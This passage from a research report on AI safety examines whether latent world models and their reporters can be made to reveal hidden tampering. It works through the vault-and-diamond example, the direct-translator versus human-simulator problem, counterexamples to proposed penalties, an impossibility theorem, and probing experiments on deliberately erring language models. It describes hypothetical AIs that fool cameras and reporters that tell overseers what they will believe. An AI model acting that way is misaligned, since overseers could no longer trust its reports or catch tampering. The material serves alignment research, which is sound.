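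This requires latent states with a physical meaning. If the generator's inputs are arbitrary vectors, the proof concerns those vectors and provides no guarantee about the real vase. But even a readable state is not enough, because the verifier also needs a limit on the largest possible error. Suppose the predicted distance between the arm and the vase after $h$ steps is $\hat d_h$, and the prediction can be wrong by at most $e_h$. The true distance then satisfies

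$$d_h \ge \hat d_h - e_h$$

If the error grows by at most 1 centimetre per step, a plan that keeps the arm at least 8 centimetres from the vase in every predicted state is provably safe for seven steps. Probe scores such as $R^2$ cannot be used to determine $e_h$, because they measure average accuracy on test data and can be high even when a few errors are very large.

The decoder creates another difficulty, since verifying one that generates large images takes too much computation. Peper and colleagues propose several small decoders, each of which draws one part of the scene. They tested three-part versions that received the exact physical state as input:

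| Environment | Decoder | Parameters | Mean squared error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Single | 200,259 | 0.029 | 0.997 |
| CartPole | Three parts | 144,665 | 0.052 | 0.996 |
| Lunar Lander | Single | 360,773 | 0.188 | 0.869 |
| Lunar Lander | Three parts | 78,101 | 0.306 | 0.629 |

The pictures remained good for CartPole but became much worse for Lunar Lander, where the decoders shrank most. The experiment measured only size and picture quality, not whether a verifier could handle the smaller decoders. Dividing the picture also gets harder as the number of objects increases, for example on a busy road.

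The hardest requirement to meet is a limit on how much the world model differs from the real world. Without it, a proof applies only to the model. Peper and colleagues call this an open problem. Nakamura and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for their filter, because errors in the world model, the failure classifier and the network $V$ can combine in ways that nobody has worked out.

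## Can a decoded prediction reveal what the sensors would miss?

An accurate decoder shows what the camera will record, so it can mislead a reviewer if the plan interferes with the camera. Christiano and colleagues examined this problem in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center. In their example of the guarded diamond, a world model may have to account for tampering to predict the footage, even though the footage looks normal. They call the task of training such a model to report what the footage leaves out *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK).

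### A correct picture of a stolen diamond

Suppose the AI that guards the vault compares two plans. In one, a trap door catches the thief and the diamond stays on its pedestal. In the other, the machinery lowers a screen in front of the camera, the screen plays a video of the diamond, and the thief leaves with the real one. Both plans end with the same camera frame $x$. If $\hat z$ is the predicted latent state and $D$ the decoder, the reconstruction loss for either plan is

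$$\lVert x - D(\hat z)\rVert^2$$

which is zero when the decoder draws the diamond on its pedestal. Drawing the empty pedestal behind the screen would raise the loss. A larger decoder, more data or a heavier weight on reconstruction would therefore only make the misleading picture sharper.

Predicting probabilities doesn't help either. The example model in the 2021 report is a variational autoencoder with a loss similar to Dreamer's. One term measures reconstruction error, and the other measures the gap between the predicted latent state and the one inferred afterwards. Both terms can be as low when the diamond has been stolen as when it is safe.

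The latent state may still contain information about the theft. A model can't predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the thief has passed unless it accounts for the screen, so Christiano and colleagues argue that the tampering must appear somewhere in its calculations. How long the latent state keeps this information depends on the later footage. If the screen might tear, the state has to record what is behind it. If nothing about the theft will reach the camera again, the model can drop the information without increasing its reconstruction loss, and no decoder or probe can then recover it. A reviewer should therefore probe the predicted states during the tampering as well as the final one.

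### Two reporters with the same loss

Grounding seems to solve this problem, because the label can be "stolen" even when the diamond looks safe in the picture. Developers could add a head, called the reporter, that takes the latent state and answers "Is the diamond in the vault?". Outside a simulator, the labels have to come from people who watch the footage and know which actions the AI took.

Christiano and colleagues describe two functions that such a reporter might learn. The direct translator finds where the latent state represents the diamond and converts that into an answer. The human simulator works out what the camera will show and predicts what a person would conclude from it:

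$$R_{\text{translator}}(z) = v(z), \qquad R_{\text{simulator}}(z) = h(D(z), a)$$

Here $v$ translates the model's representation into human terms, and $h$ imitates how a person would judge the footage and the actions $a$. The next table compares $v$ and $h$ on four training cases and one that occurs only after training.

| Case | What the camera shows | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
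|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The trap door catches a thief | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief covers the lens with a crooked photograph, then takes the diamond | Obvious photograph | No | No | No |
| After training: a perfect screen hides the theft | Diamond | None | No | Yes |

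Neither reporter makes errors on the training cases, so both have a loss of zero. Adding more cases that people judge correctly would not distinguish them.

If the developers add the perfect screen to the training data and a person fooled by it labels it "yes", the direct translator is wrong in one case out of five and the human simulator in none. If someone who knows about the theft labels it instead, the human simulator is wrong in that one case and the direct translator in none. Mistaken labels therefore favour the human simulator, and correct labels help the direct translator only when they cover a case that would fool an observer.

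When the losses are equal, training produces whichever function it finds more easily, which may be the simpler one. The human simulator's complexity depends on how people reason about the vault, while the direct translator's depends on how much the model's representation of the vault differs from theirs. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Their imaginary people see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of a few kinds of moving object. If the model tracks every cell, the translator must store the exact cell pattern of each object, so it grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The human simulator needs only rules for how the objects seem to behave, and these grow more slowly.

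For the small world models in this report, reading the state directly may be simpler than simulating a human observer. A linear probe on LeWorldModel's 192 latent numbers needs only 193 parameters to read off a coordinate of a block, far fewer than any network that draws the scene and imitates a person looking at it. But if a reconstruction loss has already made the picture easy to extract, the human simulator has less left to compute. Nobody in the studies described here has tested how much this matters.

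### More sensors and better-informed labels

A second camera could film the screen from behind, and a scale under the pedestal could register the missing weight. If the world model also has to predict these readings, its latent state has to keep more information about the scene. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, predicting touch readings similarly made stiffness easier to decode. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes several ideas motivated by the hope that another sensor or experiment would expose the tampering, but gives counterexamples to each.

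The difficulty is that the planner searches for plans that look good. Suppose 100 possible plans really protect the diamond and 1,000 merely fool the camera. Only 9% of the plans that look good are genuine. If adding a scale reduces the number of deceptive plans to ten, the share rises to 91%. But a stronger planner may also consider plans that use fakes of the right weight, and the share can fall again without any change in the readings. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that repeatedly making measurements harder to fool can produce systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly. Christiano and colleagues still recommend many independent sensors, but don't want safety to depend on them.

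The labels can also come from somebody who knows more than an observer. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong.

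The counterexample is a more thorough human simulator that checks for all 100 flaws. It matches every label the operator can supply, but still fails if the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no person understands. Using AI assistants to extend human understanding lets the operator label more cases correctly, but a world model trained directly on data may learn things faster than the assistants can explain them.

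Simulators can supply true labels even for thefts that nobody could see. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* raises the objection that sufficiently varied and realistic simulations are very hard to build, and that a reporter may translate honestly in simulation but not in the real world. This objection is serious for an AI that runs a whole building, but weaker for a robot arm on a table, where much of the research already uses simulators.

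### Penalising the wrong reporter

Developers could also add a term to the reporter's loss that is harder for the human simulator to satisfy. Christiano and colleagues reject such a proposal if they can find a possible case in which it fails, however unlikely, because they want a method that works whatever the world model has learned. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but don't estimate how often it would fail.

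| What training rewards | Why this might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| A simple reporter | It needs a few definitions, not a whole model of human reasoning | Translating a very large world model may be more complex than imitating people |
| Little computation | It can reuse conclusions that the world model has already reached | Human reasoning may be cheap to imitate |
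| Using only early steps of the prediction | The theft comes before the finished footage | Once the camera is under the thief's control, it is clear what people will believe even before the theft |
| Answers that help another AI reconstruct the world model's state | True answers carry useful information | The reporter can pass on information in code, through its wording or its answers to questions nobody can check |

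Another proposal is to penalise, during training, sudden changes in the answer between nearby latent states. In a series of thefts, the screen might go up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two camera frames and the deception succeeds. The direct translator answers "no diamond" every time, but the human simulator switches to "yes" on the tenth attempt, although the event has hardly changed.

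According to the Alignment Research Center, this fails if nearby latent states can describe very different situations. For example, a model that stored its predictions as sentences could reverse one by inserting "not". Most latent world models use vectors, which seem quite unlike sentences, but a second example applies to them directly, because a slight change in a ball's momentum can determine where it ends up a few seconds later.

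A subtler test looks for odd patterns across many answers. Suppose that a certain kind of action makes tampering likely, for reasons people don't understand. The world model gives tampering a 49% chance and a successful defence 1%, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People think tampering and defence are equally rare, so a human simulator divides the credit evenly between them. Christiano and colleagues work out what the two reporters would say:

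| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond defended | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |

In the human simulator's answers, tampering and defence almost never occur together, because either one is enough to explain the picture. Penalising this pattern would favour the translator. A more elaborate simulator could adjust its answers to pass the test, but this takes extra computation, and the researchers leave open whether some test of this kind could make honest translation take less computation than simulation.

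In practice, they advise training several reporters with different data and penalties, and treating a plan as unsafe if any of them reports tampering. Only one reporter then has to be right about each problem, but there will be more false alarms.

### Making the world model use human concepts

If the problem is that the world model's concepts differ from ours, developers could change the world model instead of the reporter. They could add a bottleneck that passes on only named variables. They could also have a separate module that works with human concepts make part of the prediction. The module's output would be useful only if the world model gave it a correct description of the situation, so training would favor correct descriptions.

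The Alignment Research Center gives an example of leakage. The world model could produce a description of an imaginary room, unrelated to the vault, in which a computer is running whatever calculation the model needs. To predict what happens in the room, the module would have to carry out that calculation.

A model made to use human concepts may also predict less accurately. Christiano and colleagues are looking for a method that leaves the model about as capable as before and needs about as much compute, because otherwise somebody will have a reason to use the unconstrained version. If the best model has no variable for "diamond", forcing it to have one fails this requirement. The variable may also keep its name while its meaning changes. A developer who can accept a less capable robot doesn't have to meet such a strict requirement, so this approach is more promising in practice than in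 the worst case.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the argument about two reporters as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. An agent answers a question about a variable $Y$ that its developers can't observe. An evaluator, which may be a person or a program, makes its best guess $E$ of the value of $Y$. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer equals $E$ and 0 otherwise. An honest answer is the value of $Y$ that is most probable under the agent's own model. An agent that always answers with the evaluator's guess is called an evaluation simulator, a general version of the human simulator.

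Suppose the evaluator is never wrong in the situations used for training but is wrong in at least one other situation, and the training method might produce any agent that performs optimally in training. By the theorem, the method may then produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares two goals, matching the truth and matching the evaluator. Both goals reward exactly the same answers in training, so an agent that always tries to match the evaluator is optimal in training, and training might produce it. That agent gives the wrong answer in the situation where the evaluator is wrong.

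So the theorem means we can't be certain of avoiding the bad outcome. It doesn't establish how likely that outcome is, and real training methods usually favor some solutions over others. A companion theorem gives a stronger result: if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent is dishonest. That result needs further assumptions, including that the agent's answers affect its reward but not the events being judged.

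Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that questions refer to those variables unambiguously, and that the agent makes no mistakes about what it observes. This leaves out the mismatch of concepts that worried Christiano and colleagues, and the guarantee fails even so. The paper offers no solution, but each assumption suggests a kind of design that the theorem doesn't cover:

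| Design | Assumption it breaks | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that works only in a simulator, with labels from the true state | The evaluator is wrong somewhere | Nothing there, but the guarantee ends when the agent leaves the simulator |
| A linear probe, or a reporter with a well-chosen penalty | Training is indifferent | That the preference favours the direct translator |
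| Feedback on how the reporter computes its answers | Training depends only on answers | That researchers can tell translation from simulation |
| Variables with a built-in meaning, as in AXIOM | An evaluator's judgements train the answers | That the variables describe the room and not a picture on a screen |

AXIOM would fail the last of these tests because it models pixels and would treat the filmed diamond as an object. Giving a reporter access to the latent state does not solve the problem by itself, because the reporters in the vault example already have that access and their training rewards only their answers.

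### Might world models settle on our concepts anyway?

Direct translation may usually be easy, because a person and a world model that predict the same room have to deal with the same regularities. The parts of a solid object move together, so one position and one orientation summarise thousands of pixels, and any learner with limited capacity gains by using that summary. Alignment researchers call a version of this argument the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it holds for diamonds and cameras, the direct translator can be simple, and a preference for simple reporters would favour it.

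A theorem by Richens and Everitt, on which Friedl and colleagues rely, gives this some formal support. In almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that performs nearly optimally under every change to the environment must have learned a close approximation of the environment's causal structure. However, the theorem assumes a fixed list of variables. It shows that a capable agent learns how those variables are related, but it doesn't show that an agent would arrive at the same variables on its own.

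LeWorldModel provides mixed evidence. It made block positions easy to read, but it lost the gripper's yaw and almost entirely left out the red ball. Christiano and colleagues accept that large language models may think mostly in human concepts, but they consider it just as possible that some of the thinking is alien and will become more so as models improve.

Shared concepts would not be enough to solve the problem, because the impossibility theorem already assumes them. "What a person would believe" is also a human concept, and a model trained on enough human behaviour may represent it as clearly as it represents the diamond. A world model trained only on videos of a robot arm probably has no such representation, so its reporter would have to learn the human simulator from the labels alone. This is a reason to be more hopeful about narrow world models than general ones.

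### Language models that give wrong answers

The most direct experiment on this question described here used language models. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight models of up to 12 billion parameters separately on each of 12 sets of questions. Each trained model answered correctly when the question contained the name Alice and made systematic errors when the name was Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model given Bob's name accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

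The researchers then trained linear probes on the models' internal activations, using only Alice's questions. The correct answer and the model's output are the same for those questions, so a probe could learn to track either one, which is the same ambiguity as in the vault. The correct answer and the output differ on Bob's questions. To make the test harder, the researchers trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

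Performance is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe that had learned Bob's errors reached 0.53, and one trained on correct labels for Alice's questions reached 0.87. The best probe trained on easy questions reached 0.79, closing 75% of the gap between those scores. Without the increase in difficulty, the best method closed 89% of the gap. Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The researchers could choose a layer without any of Bob's questions, by taking the earliest one that worked nearly as well as the best layer on Alice's questions.

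They also tried to detect the errors without correcting them. A detector trained only on Alice's easy questions measured how unusual the probes' outputs were across all layers, and it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a more ambitious version for the vault, which is to find the normal reason why the diamond appears on camera and then test whether that reason still applies to a new plan. A reviewer would only need to learn that something other than a diamond on a pedestal was producing the picture, without having to understand the tampering.

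### How much carries over to world models?

These experiments show that training a probe on cases people can judge doesn't always produce the wrong reporter, even when the labels don't rule that reporter out. This is evidence against reading the impossibility theorem as a prediction of what training will produce.

Three differences limit what this result implies for latent world models. First, language models learn from text that people wrote, which is full of claims about what is true, so representing truth in a form close to ours helps them predict it. A model that learns from video has no such guide. Second, Mallen and colleagues added the errors by retraining models that had probably already learned many of the right answers, and the probes did slightly worse when this retraining changed all the weights instead of a small set of added ones. A world model's latent state may never have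 contained the facts about a theft, or may have lost them once they stopped affecting the footage. Third, the wrong answers followed rules that the researchers had chosen and were marked by a name in the question; they did not come from a planner searching for a deception that would succeed.

The experimental design does carry over, and it is easy to run in a simulator. Researchers could build a small simulated vault, train a world model on its camera footage, and fit a reporter using only thefts that are visible on camera. They could then test the reporter on thefts hidden behind a perfect screen, using both encoded and predicted states. If it classifies the diamond as gone, it has learned something close to direct translation. If it classifies the diamond as safe, a second probe, trained on the simulator's true labels for hidden thefts, would help show whether the latent state lacked information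 about the theft or the reporter had learned to rely on what the camera shows.
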